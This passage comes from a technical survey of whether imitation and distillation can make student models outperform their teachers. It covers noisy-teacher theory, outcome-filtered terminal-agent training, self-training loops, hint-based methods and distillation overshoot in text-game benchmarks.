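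A simplified version of the proof shows why. In it, a traveller moves down a long corridor where one action at each step leads forward and every other action leads into a pit with no way out. Two possible clean experts behave identically until the last door, where one turns left and the other turns right. The student has to find out which of them it is copying. Noise drops the teacher into a pit on most long attempts, and a record that ends in a pit contains no information about the last door. At 5% noise and 200 steps, only about one record in 27,000 reaches the last door. This limits every method of learning from fixed records, because so few of them contain the information the student needs.

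A student that acts for itself can walk to the last door, since both possible experts agree on how to get there. It can then ask the noisy teacher what to do. The answer may be wrong, but the teacher's earlier errors no longer matter, and over repeated attempts the student can tell which answer is more common. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of attempts this approach needs grows no faster than the square of the task's length:

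$$n \gtrsim \frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\eta)^2}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student chooses among and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall. The student never receives a reward. It learns only from what the teacher would have done at each step, as in on-policy distillation.

This bound assumes that the student knows the amount and form of the noise. The researchers also prove a result for unknown noise, provided the clean expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the noise puts at most a share $\rho$ of its probability on any one action, they require $\eta(1 + \rho) < 1$. The teacher takes the right action at least $1 - \eta$ of the time and any particular wrong action at most $\eta\rho$ of the time, so the condition guarantees that the right action is the most common. This is the same requirement as for voting, but it applies at every step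 the student reaches.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which a model adds 31 numbers and writes the running total, modulo 7, after each. Their noisy teacher replaced a total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first error it produced only random digits. Only about 0.3% of its records had no errors. A student that copied the records learned nothing, while students trained by the new method reached perfect accuracy.

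Ordinary on-policy distillation also failed, because the student samples its own steps at random and its mistakes led it into situations where the teacher's answers were useless. The new method has the student take its most likely step each time. When the teacher was noise-free, the student learned fastest by copying fixed records.

The experiment is deliberately unfavorable to copying because one error ruins the rest of a record, and the corridor proof depends on the same condition. A real teacher may notice a mistake and recover, as the coding agent in the first section did, and then its record is still useful.

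A second experiment used school mathematics problems. The teacher, a model with one billion parameters, solved 60% of them at a temperature of 1 and none at a temperature of 4, where its output was often gibberish. Even with the teacher at a temperature of 4, the new method raised a smaller student above its starting score of 9%. But the best students trained from the teacher at a temperature of 1 reached only about 40%, below the teacher's own 60%. Removing noise lets a student beat a teacher that performs below its own ability, but that doesn't mean the student exceeds that ability. Some of the gain may not come from the teacher, since Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, matched ordinary on-policy distillation without a teacher by penalising a student's unlikely tokens.

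### From facts to actions

A student can become more reliable by cancelling out its teachers' errors, and competent in more areas by imitating the right expert in each. Both could make it better overall than any of its teachers, but at each step it does something that at least one teacher does in such a situation. Only combining different teachers' skills could let it complete a task that none of them can.

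One teacher's records might show how to trace a failed test to a missing function, and another's how to write a wrapper once a function is known to be missing. A student that combined the two could make a repair that neither teacher could make alone. Researchers in control and robotics call this stitching. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) points out that a starting point and a goal may each be common in the training data yet never occur in the same trajectory. It hypothesizes that methods that imitate behaviour directed at a stated goal do not stitch, and warns that more data alone does not guarantee that they will. It proposes relabelling a trajectory with a goal from another trajectory that overlaps it, so that the student practises aiming for places the original trajectory never reached.

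*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) also reports that imitation often fails on new combinations of familiar behaviour. Adding an objective that changes how the model represents situations gave the best average results among the methods compared on a demanding set of control tasks. This evidence about actions suggests that imitation can combine behaviour when developers design the training for it, but it comes from control tasks, not from language models that use computers.

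Even a student that stitched perfectly would be limited to steps that at least one of its teachers had taken. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover "skill discovery". Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because a model that tries actions for itself can find one that nobody demonstrated.

Reinforcement learning has less of an advantage over imitation in combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned a model on mathematical sub-problems, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. The model improved substantially if its fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains. Without them it did not improve at all, even though it could solve the separate parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning on separate skills was not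 enough to teach a model to combine them. An earlier study cited in *Select and Improve* found the opposite, so the question is still open. If the newer results hold for agents, developers who want a model to combine skills will need to give it examples of combined skills whichever kind of training they use, and imitation can supply those examples.

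## Terminal agents trained on successful attempts

A terminal is a text window where a user types commands and the computer prints the results. An agent with access to one can install software, edit files and run programs, and a script can then test whether it did what the task required. The students trained on invented facts had no such test, because nothing in their training data marked which expert was right. With a test, a developer can use outcome filtering, which means discarding the trajectories that failed and training a student only on those that succeeded. In principle, this can make a student much better than its teacher, but a comparison of four teachers shows that it often doesn't.

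### Four teachers, one set of tasks

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined whether the best agent is also the best one to copy. They turned questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow into terminal tasks, each with its own files, reference solution and tests, and kept only the tasks whose reference solution passed. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted the tasks.

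For the main comparison, the researchers took 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher on the same set of tasks. They fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on each teacher's trajectories and tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of hard terminal tasks.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters | Teacher's average turns per task | Actions that followed a relevant inspection |
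|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% | 3.8 | 2.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% | 5.4 | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% | 6.7 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 7.3 | 13.4% |

No student scored higher than its teacher. The closest was the larger student trained on DeepSeek's attempts, which scored about half as much as DeepSeek. A final version, trained on 15,300 DeepSeek trajectories, reached 24.3%. The students learned a great deal, since the same models had scored only 2.5% and 3.4% before this training. But DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the larger student, so the result is weak evidence of what a student of the teacher's size could do.

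Surprisingly, Claude was the best agent but produced the worst students, and DeepSeek, the worst agent, produced the best. The experiment's design accounts for some of this. The common set contained only tasks that all four teachers could solve, so it left out any that only Claude could solve, and Claude's solutions to those might have been its most useful to learn from. The experiment therefore shows only that Claude's solutions to shared tasks were worse to copy, not that Claude is a worse teacher in general.

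### Why Claude's solutions taught less

Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from how often a teacher inspects files and folders before acting on them. They counted an action as supported if an earlier command had inspected the relevant file or folder, for example by reading a script before running it. The last column of the table gives the share of supported actions. Claude tended to go straight to a solution, and a student that copies such a trajectory learns a sequence of commands but not how to find out which commands a new task needs.

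The best evidence comes from changing one teacher's habits. The researchers told Claude to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything and had it solve the same tasks again. Claude's share of supported actions rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose by about four points, to 19.5%. Claude's pass rate on the full set of training tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%.

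In another test, the students could still see DeepSeek's inspections and their results but were not trained to produce them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Because this also meant training on many fewer steps, the researchers ran a comparison with equal numbers of steps. Leaving out relevant inspections lowered the score by about three points, and leaving out the same number of other inspections lowered it by about one.

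When DeepSeek solved a task several times, its shortest solutions produced better students than its longest, which contained more errors and recoveries, so longer trajectories were not better in themselves. Another possible reason for Claude's poor results is that Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks. It may have been able to guess what was in the files without opening them, and no student could copy that ability.

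The larger student also learned from failed attempts. After training on 2,500 trajectories in which DeepSeek had failed, it scored 16.1%, slightly more than the student trained on 8,100 successful Claude trajectories. The smaller student learned little from the failures and scored 3.5%.

### What a filter adds

Suppose a teacher solves half of all tasks 40% of the time and never solves the rest, so that its average score is 20%. A developer lets it attempt every task eight times and keeps the successes. If the teacher's chance of solving a task is $a$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is

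$$1-(1-a)^m$$

For the solvable tasks this is $1 - 0.6^8$, or 98%. An ideal student that learned to repeat every success would score 98% on half the tasks and zero on the others, or about 49% overall. This is more than double its teacher's score, even though the student would only be repeating things the teacher had already done.

A student that relied on its teacher's errors cancelling out might gain nothing here, because it would still learn a mistake the teacher makes in most attempts. Filtering out failed attempts removes that mistake, however common it is.

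The ideal student still can't exceed 50%, the share of tasks within the teacher's coverage. Coverage depends on how many attempts the developer runs per task. If the teacher solves a task 1% of the time, eight attempts will probably all fail, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

The same argument applies when the teacher is the best existing agent. If that agent solves some tasks only occasionally, and a test can detect when it does, an ideal student trained on its successes would outperform it. In principle, outcome filtering can therefore exceed the frontier limit as well as the teacher limit.

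The terminal students were far from ideal, partly because of their size. They also had little to gain from filtering out failed attempts, because the teacher already passed 88.7% of the training tasks. The final test used different and harder tasks, where a recorded success helps only if the student can generalise from it.

In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a student model that outperformed the model it mostly learned from. Their system turns a plain-language request into a formal planning problem and repairs it until a checker accepts the resulting plan. At each step, a language model chooses which of 21 repair tools to apply. The researchers recorded GPT-5-mini's choices, discarded every trajectory that did not end in an accepted plan, and trained a model with eight billion parameters on the rest.

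| Set of planning problems | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Natural Plan | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Classical planning | 93.0% | 93.0% (on part of the set) | 95.8% |

Mangannavar and colleagues report that the filter was essential, but the student had other help. Three handwritten rules determined about a third of its decisions, and the researchers multiplied the data by rewording problems and collected some trajectories from Gemini 3 Flash. If Gemini counts as a teacher, the student scored below its best teacher on the first two sets, and the third comparison is not direct.

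### Good steps in failed attempts

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the filter contributes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter student on software-repair trajectories, half of them successful and half not, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in seven |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% | not reported |
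| 5,000 failures | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 successes, and the failures without their harmful steps | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Most of the improvement came from copying the teacher, whether or not its attempts succeeded. Training on failures alone raised the score by about 20 points, while removing failures from the mixed data added only 2.4 points. Failed attempts contain plenty of competent work. After reading 20 trajectories closely, the researchers judged that at most 24% of the steps in the unsuccessful ones were mistakes.

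The last row shows a finer filter. A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, marked the steps in each failed trajectory that led away from a solution. The student still had those steps in its context but was not trained to produce them, so it could learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make it.

This raised the score by another 1.3 points over successes alone, a small but statistically significant gain. A better judge might have increased the gain, since Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps in a set of 444 human-labelled steps. The student got worse when the steps Claude marked were also removed from successful trajectories. The share of problems solved at least once in seven attempts did not change, which suggests that filtering by step made the student more reliable without expanding the range of problems it could solve.

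Keeping failed attempts may matter more for long tasks. *AREX-2* (2026), which trains agents to improve a solution over many rounds, points out that solutions that pass immediately are the easiest to collect, so developers who keep only successes lose examples of long improvement first.

### When a model copies its own successes

A student that starts as a copy of its teacher is the same size, so a smaller size can't hold it back. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model reason through thousands of questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned the original model on it. The improved model then produced the data for another round.

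Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar method, ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. On problems outside the training set, accuracy rose by about six percentage points for both a smaller and a larger model. In these experiments, the student beat the teacher that wrote its training data, which was an earlier version of the same model.

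Both papers connect the method to reinforcement learning. The direction in which to change the parameters to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ from the first section fastest is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

Failures contribute nothing to the gradient because their reward is zero. The gradient points in the direction that makes the successful trajectories more likely, which is the same direction as imitating them. The first small step of training a model on its own successes is therefore a step of reinforcement learning.

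Suppose the developer doesn't stop at a small step but trains until the imitation is perfect, with unlimited data. The new model then produces the old model's successful attempts, in their old proportions, and nothing else:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\,R(\tau)}{a(x)}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the old model's chance of solving task $x$. On every task where that chance is above zero, the new model succeeds every time. This is policy improvement, the reinforcement learning term for a change to a better way of acting. The same formula applies when the old model is a separate teacher, so the student learns an improved version of the teacher's behaviour.

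### Whether this counts as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the case that it does. They show that imitating selected data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. One way to derive such a bound uses the fact that a positive number is never smaller than one plus its logarithm. If $\mu$ is the model that produced the trajectories, then

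$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}R(\tau)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[R(\tau)\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\right)\right]$$

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average of $R(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$, which is the objective of imitating the successes. The two sides are equal when the student behaves exactly like $\mu$, and the gap between them widens as the student changes. Qin and Springenberg get a tighter bound by reweighting the data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also classifies filtered imitation as reinforcement learning, under the name "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

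Others classify training on successful attempts by how the model is updated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, counts fitting a model to recorded actions as supervised learning even if the model collected those actions itself. Mangannavar and colleagues likewise stress that they use their checker to select trajectories for the data, not to compute the loss.

The mathematical argument may also be too broad. *GFT* (2026) shows that even unfiltered imitation of an expert can be written as reinforcement learning with a rare reward for producing the expert's answer. If that were enough to make a method reinforcement learning, all imitation would qualify, and the distinction would be useless.

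Standard reinforcement learning collects new attempts after each small update, while filtered imitation keeps training on a batch that an older model produced and learns nothing from failures. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training without negative examples pushes a model to stay close to the one that produced its data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new attempts. *Agent Q* (2024) found that filtered imitation tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

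The more useful distinction is probably how much of the reinforcement learning loop a developer runs. Filtering another model's trajectories once uses a reward to choose data, but the student never acts during training. If a developer repeatedly has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and trains it on the best ones, that is reinforcement learning in large steps, regardless of the loss function.

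Whether filtered imitation counts as imitation or as reinforcement learning also affects the argument about limits. If it counts as imitation, the claim that imitation cannot exceed its teacher is false. If it counts as reinforcement learning, the claim may still hold for pure copying, but a rule that permits "imitation" would have to exclude much of what developers now call imitation, and inspectors would need to know how a developer had selected its data.

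### What more rounds can add

Imitation can cancel out teachers' scattered errors only once. A student that always makes its teachers' most popular choice has no scattered errors left, so a second student that copies it gains nothing. Filtering for successful attempts can keep helping, but only if each round makes new tasks solvable.

In the example, the ideal student scores 49% after one round. If it still has no chance on the other half of the tasks, another round can add at most one point. But suppose practice on the solvable tasks generalises, giving the student a 10% chance on a fifth of the previously impossible tasks. With eight attempts per task, it would solve 57% of these at least once. Training on those successes would raise the ideal score to about 55%, and the skills it learned might help it solve still more tasks.

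Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse this loop with limited data. If $V_t$ is the model's success rate after round $t$ and $n$ is the number of questions it attempts in each round, their guarantee has roughly the form

$$V_{t+1} \ge 1 - \gamma - \frac{C}{\sqrt{n V_t}}$$

$nV_t$ is roughly the number of successes available for training. $\gamma$ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and $C$ depends on the model and on how certain the guarantee has to be. A better model produces more successes, which make the next model better. With illustrative values of 0.05 for $\gamma$ and 0.1 for $C/\sqrt{n}$, a model that starts at 20% is guaranteed at least 73% after one round, 83% after two and 84% after three. Most of the gain comes in the first round, and the guarantee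 then levels off below $1-\gamma$.

The guarantee rises with each round only if the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy for the original model. Liu and colleagues also prove that moving from easier to harder tasks can give a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture, if difficulty increases in moderate steps and there are enough questions.

Their analysis assumes that the model has some chance of answering every question correctly, on the grounds that a language model gives at least a tiny probability to any reasonable text. But a developer who samples eight attempts will almost never see a one-in-a-million success, so in practice the loop depends on whether training raises such tiny chances enough for successes to appear in the samples.

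Singh and colleagues found some evidence that imitation can create new skill. After training, their larger model was more likely to solve an unseen mathematics problem at least once, at every number of attempts they tried. Three rounds of training also gave slightly higher accuracy (41.9%) than a single round with three times as many solutions per problem (40.3%). But on programming problems, the second round made the models worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, because they had only 2,342 of these problems to train on.

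Agents likewise improve early and then plateau. In *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), one round of training on top-rated trajectories increased the number of such trajectories by 55% in one shopping domain and 43% in another. Later rounds added less, and the sixth made the agent worse. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a robot retrained on its own successes also stopped improving after an initial gain.

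In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a 27-billion-parameter model to operate a computer through its screen and terminal. They extract tasks from instructional videos, break them into basic operations and recombine these into new tasks with automatic checks. After each round of imitation, they look for the model's weaknesses and collect more data in those areas. The three rounds used 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 new tasks.

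When the gains from imitation began to level off, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning. This raised scores by about 15 points on each of the two hardest tests.

| Test | Original model | After all training | Approximate gain from the final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 | 15 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 | 15 |

By subtraction, the rounds of imitation added about 21 points on the first test and 9 on the second. Imitation thus took the model from almost no success to moderate success, and reinforcement learning helped especially on the harder test. The comparison doesn't show how much a fourth round of imitation on the same tasks would have added.

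Yu and colleagues normally use a stronger model to construct tasks and check trajectories. In another experiment, the model in training did this work for its own next round and improved only a little. The developer of the world's best agent has no stronger model to use, so it might find repeated imitation less productive than the results with a stronger model suggest. The finished model remained behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on all four main tests.

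### Teachers who get hints

Filtering can't help with a task that the teacher never solves, and Zelikman and colleagues' loop got stuck on such tasks. They therefore showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Before training, they removed the answer from the question, so that the example looked as though the model had worked it out alone. The student could then learn from problems that its teacher couldn't solve unaided. A model that began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right after 16 rounds of the full method.

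A model that is given the answer may write a poor justification for it. Singh and colleagues tried this kind of hint and found many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Similarly, a teacher agent that already knows which file contains the fault has no need to look for it. Its trajectories may then omit the search, which Yang and colleagues' results suggest is what a student most needs to copy.

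Yu and colleagues' hints leave more for the agent to work out. When an attempt fails, another model finds the step where it went wrong and describes the problem without giving the solution. The agent then returns to the last good state and tries again. On tasks that combined 40 operations across three applications, this raised the success rate from 14.6% to 49.8%. On the hardest tasks, with 50 operations across eight applications, agents that restarted from the beginning never succeeded, while those that returned to the last good state with feedback succeeded 18.7% of the time. Some of this gain comes from not having to repeat the earlier steps, but the student still gets successful attempts to learn from that ordinary attempts would not have produced.

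A student can also learn one step at a time from a teacher that has been given hints. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) studies a form of on-policy distillation that needs no stronger model, because the same model is both teacher and student. The student attempts a problem unaided. The teacher sees the attempt and some feedback, such as an error message, a critique or a correct solution, and supplies the probabilities that the student should have had at each step.

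Agrawal and colleagues prove that a better teacher does not guarantee a better student. The following numbers illustrate their argument, which uses a choice among three actions.

| | Excellent action (reward 1) | Mediocre action (reward 0.5) | Bad action (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| Student before training | 1% | 80% | 19% | 0.41 |
| Student after a small step with reverse KL | 2% | 73% | 25% | 0.38 |

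Reverse KL, a common objective for on-policy distillation, penalises the student mainly for choosing actions that the teacher would rarely choose. Suppose the student can take a mediocre, a bad or an excellent action, and it differs most from a better teacher in how often it takes the mediocre one. Training first makes the student choose the mediocre action less. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad action, because the student already chose it far more often than the excellent one. The student therefore gets worse as it moves closer to the teacher. It would recover if it went on to match the teacher exactly, but it often can't do that when the teacher has a hint that the student lacks.

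Cross-entropy, the ordinary imitation loss, does guarantee improvement under idealised conditions when applied to the situations the student reaches. In the example, each small step moves the student's probabilities along a straight line towards the teacher's, so the student's average reward must rise. Agrawal and colleagues' method did better than standard reinforcement learning and earlier forms of self-distillation on scientific reasoning, programming and difficult mathematics.

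How much hints can improve the best existing system depends on where they come from. Correct solutions are available only for tasks somebody has already solved, but error messages and test results are available for any task a computer can run. Even a model with no better teacher can therefore learn from them.

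## Small agents that overtake the model correcting them

In on-policy distillation, the student acts and the teacher corrects every step. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found that small models trained this way can pass a much larger teacher partway through training and then lose most of their lead, which they call distillation overshoot. This is surprising because one would expect the student to approach the teacher's level and stop there.

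### Correcting one household task

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and types a command, and the game describes the result. In one task, the agent has to heat an apple and put it on a side table.

The student plays the whole game by itself. At each step, the teacher reads the same history and computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student gives option $v$ a probability of $p(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q(v)$, the slope of the loss is

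$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - q(v)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $z_v$ is the raw score that the student converts into a probability. Training lowers an option's score when the student gives it a higher probability than the teacher does, and raises the score when the student gives it a lower one. As in ordinary imitation, training doesn't take success into account, so it treats a successful departure from the teacher's habits the same way as a mistake.

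Both effects occurred in the apple task. The student, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, at first gave the command "go to microwave" a probability of about one in 10,000. By the fifteenth update the probability was 87%, and the student could complete the task. Over the same period, the probability it gave the correct command "heat apple" fell from 82% to 58%, because its 27-billion-parameter teacher gave that command only 7.6%.

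### Past the teacher and back

Zhong and colleagues trained this student and a small Gemma 4 model, whose teacher had 31 billion parameters. They used ALFWorld; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments. The teachers were general models with no special training for these games. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows results for a modified method described below.

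| Test and student | Student before training | Teacher | Student at its best | Student at the end | With protected choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 16.5 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 11.6 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 27.3 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 7.9 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma | 22.6 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |
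| ScienceWorld, Qwen | 6.1 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 55.9 |

On ALFWorld, the Gemma student rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, 14 points above its teacher, before ending at 73.7%. At their best, students beat their teachers in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, on ScienceWorld, the Gemma student never caught up with its teacher.

The researchers chose each best checkpoint by looking at the test results, which inflates the peak scores. The final scores avoid this bias, and four of the six still exceed the teacher's, by 0.7 to 4.8 points. Ordinary on-policy distillation uses no information about success during training, so these smaller leads are better evidence of what imitation can do alone. A developer who stopped training at the first drop in success on the training tasks would have found Gemma's ALFWorld peak, but would have stopped Qwen at 79.8%, just below its teacher.

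### Repair and erosion

Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher repairs the student's weak decisions faster than it wears down the student's good ones. They illustrate it with a task that requires two correct decisions. The student's chance of getting decision $i$ right is $p_i$, the teacher's is $q_i$, and training changes the student at the rate

$$\dot p_i = \lambda_i\, p_i (1 - p_i)(q_i - p_i)$$

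where $\lambda_i$ sets how quickly that decision responds. Their example has a student that is excellent at one decision and terrible at the other, with the terrible one responding 40 times as fast.

| | Decision the student starts out good at | Decision the student starts out bad at | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83% | 83% | 68.9% |
| Student before training | 99% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Student at its peak | about 99% | about 83% | 82.0% |
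| Student after very long training | 83% | 83% | 68.9% |

The researchers prove that such a student must overtake the teacher and later fall back towards its level if the product of $\lambda_i$, $q_i$ and $1-q_i$ is larger for the weak decision than for the strong one. When the teacher is equally good at both, as here, this only requires the weak decision to respond faster. The imitation loss falls throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would think the agent was still improving while it got worse.

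In this model, neither probability crosses the teacher's value. The student can therefore do no better than 0.99 × 0.83, or 82.2%, which combines its own strength at one decision with the teacher's at the other. A student that starts no better than the teacher at either decision cannot overtake it. In the noisy-expert theorem, by contrast, a student needs no strengths of its own because it gains by cancelling its teacher's random errors.

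The ALFWorld results fit the explanation. At their peaks, both students solved 57.4% of the tasks their teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16.0% (Qwen) and 4.7% (Gemma). The students also solved more than 93% of the tasks their teachers usually solved. Part of the students' lead on the first group comes from how the tasks were grouped, since any model whose failures differ from the teacher's will look good on tasks chosen for the teacher's failures. But the grouping cannot explain why the students' success rate on those same tasks later fell from 57.4% to 30.9% for Qwen and 38.8% for Gemma.

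The researchers also tracked the probability of individual commands. In the five updates after Qwen's peak, the average probability of commands that had worked but that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 36% to 12%, while the average for commands the teacher supported rose from 80% to 89%. For each of the 25 tasks that Qwen solved at its peak but not at the end, they found the command whose probability had fallen most. The typical fall was 41-fold, compared with 7-fold in tasks that Qwen still solved. They identified these commands after the fact, so this alone doesn't prove that the falls caused the failures.

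### Protecting the choices that worked

Zhong and colleagues give stronger evidence by preventing the erosion and measuring what happens. When the student's attempt succeeds, their modified training method, Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation, drops the teacher's correction for any command the teacher rates lower than the student does. If that command's probability is below 50%, the method also pushes it back up. The teacher corrects everything else as before.

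Students trained this way finished 0.6 to 20 points above their teachers in all six comparisons, and also above the best checkpoints of ordinary on-policy distillation. Most of the gain came from dropping the harmful corrections. On ALFWorld, this raised the final scores to 87.8% for Qwen and 87.0% for Gemma, and the push added another three and two points, respectively.

However, the method has to know whether each attempt succeeded, which is the same information that reinforcement learning uses as a reward. Like outcome filtering, it therefore can't show what imitation achieves without that information. The success signal alone helped the Qwen student more than the teacher's corrections alone, and using both helped most. The student averaged 60.3% on the three tests after standard reinforcement learning with the same signal, 53.3% after ordinary on-policy distillation, and 65.7% after the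 modified method, which took about a quarter of the processor time that reinforcement learning needed.

### A small model that outshops a large one

*Look Ahead Before You Distill* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1.7-billion-parameter student that beat a general 32-billion-parameter teacher on WebShop, 57.7% to 51.0%. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's score only from 31.0% to 31.7%.

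The method finds the step in the student's attempt where the teacher disagrees most. It restores the game to that point, lets the teacher take one step, and has the student take the next three. If the student then writes more of what the teacher would have written, the method adds the teacher's step to the training data. This check doesn't use the reward, but early in training the student starts partway through recorded successful attempts, so the training still uses some information about success.

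The student's higher score is at best weak evidence that it overtook the teacher. The test had only 100 shopping sessions, so chance alone can easily move a score by five points. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, so the teacher could probably score higher than 51.0%. The same student scored below the teacher on ALFWorld (40.4% against 50.0%) and ScienceWorld (6.8% against 12.0%).

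A larger student, with four billion parameters, scored only 50.0% on WebShop. It hit the step limit in 51% of sessions, compared with 32% for the smaller student, which took simpler and more direct routes. The smaller student may therefore succeed because it buys promptly, which suits WebShop, rather than because it judges products better.

### Teachers trained on the task

General teachers may be easy to overtake because they aren't adapted to a game's quirks. The Gemma teacher solved every ALFWorld task that just required moving an object, but only 36% of those that required cleaning one first. Beating teachers trained on the game with reinforcement learning is a harder test for students.

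Chen and colleagues tried this with an eight-billion-parameter teacher. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a seven-billion-parameter teacher and a curriculum that gradually lengthens the part of the task the student must handle. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained teachers the same size as their students and gave only the teachers written advice.

| Study | Test | Student's parameters | Teacher | Ordinary on-policy distillation | Modified method |
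|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ALFWorld | 4 billion | 79.9% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 7 billion | 85.7% | 75.4% | 86.4% |
| Yu, Lu and colleagues | ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 81.2% | 71.1% | 89.8% |
| Yu, Lu and colleagues | ALFWorld | 3 billion | 79.7% | 74.2% | 93.8% |
| Yu, Lu and colleagues | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 90.6% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
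| Chen and colleagues | WebShop | 4 billion | 61.0% | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Yu, Lu and colleagues | WebShop | 1.5 billion | 67.9% | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| Yu, Lu and colleagues | WebShop | 3 billion | 64.8% | 66.4% | 77.3% |
| Yu, Lu and colleagues | WebShop | 7 billion | 78.9% | 78.1% | 84.4% |

On ALFWorld, every student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation scored 4 to 13 points below its specialised teacher. On WebShop, students roughly matched their teachers. Chen and colleagues' method beat the specialised teacher by five points on WebShop, again over 100 sessions, and lost to it by six on ALFWorld. In familiar rooms, the curriculum student won by one task out of 140.

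Only Yu, Lu and colleagues trained students that clearly and consistently overtook the teacher, and their method adds reinforcement learning. The student learns from the teacher and the reward together until it stops getting closer to the teacher and has reached 90% of the teacher's success rate. Training then continues on the reward alone. When the researchers instead dropped the reward and kept the teacher, the student's performance fell, as the erosion explanation predicts.

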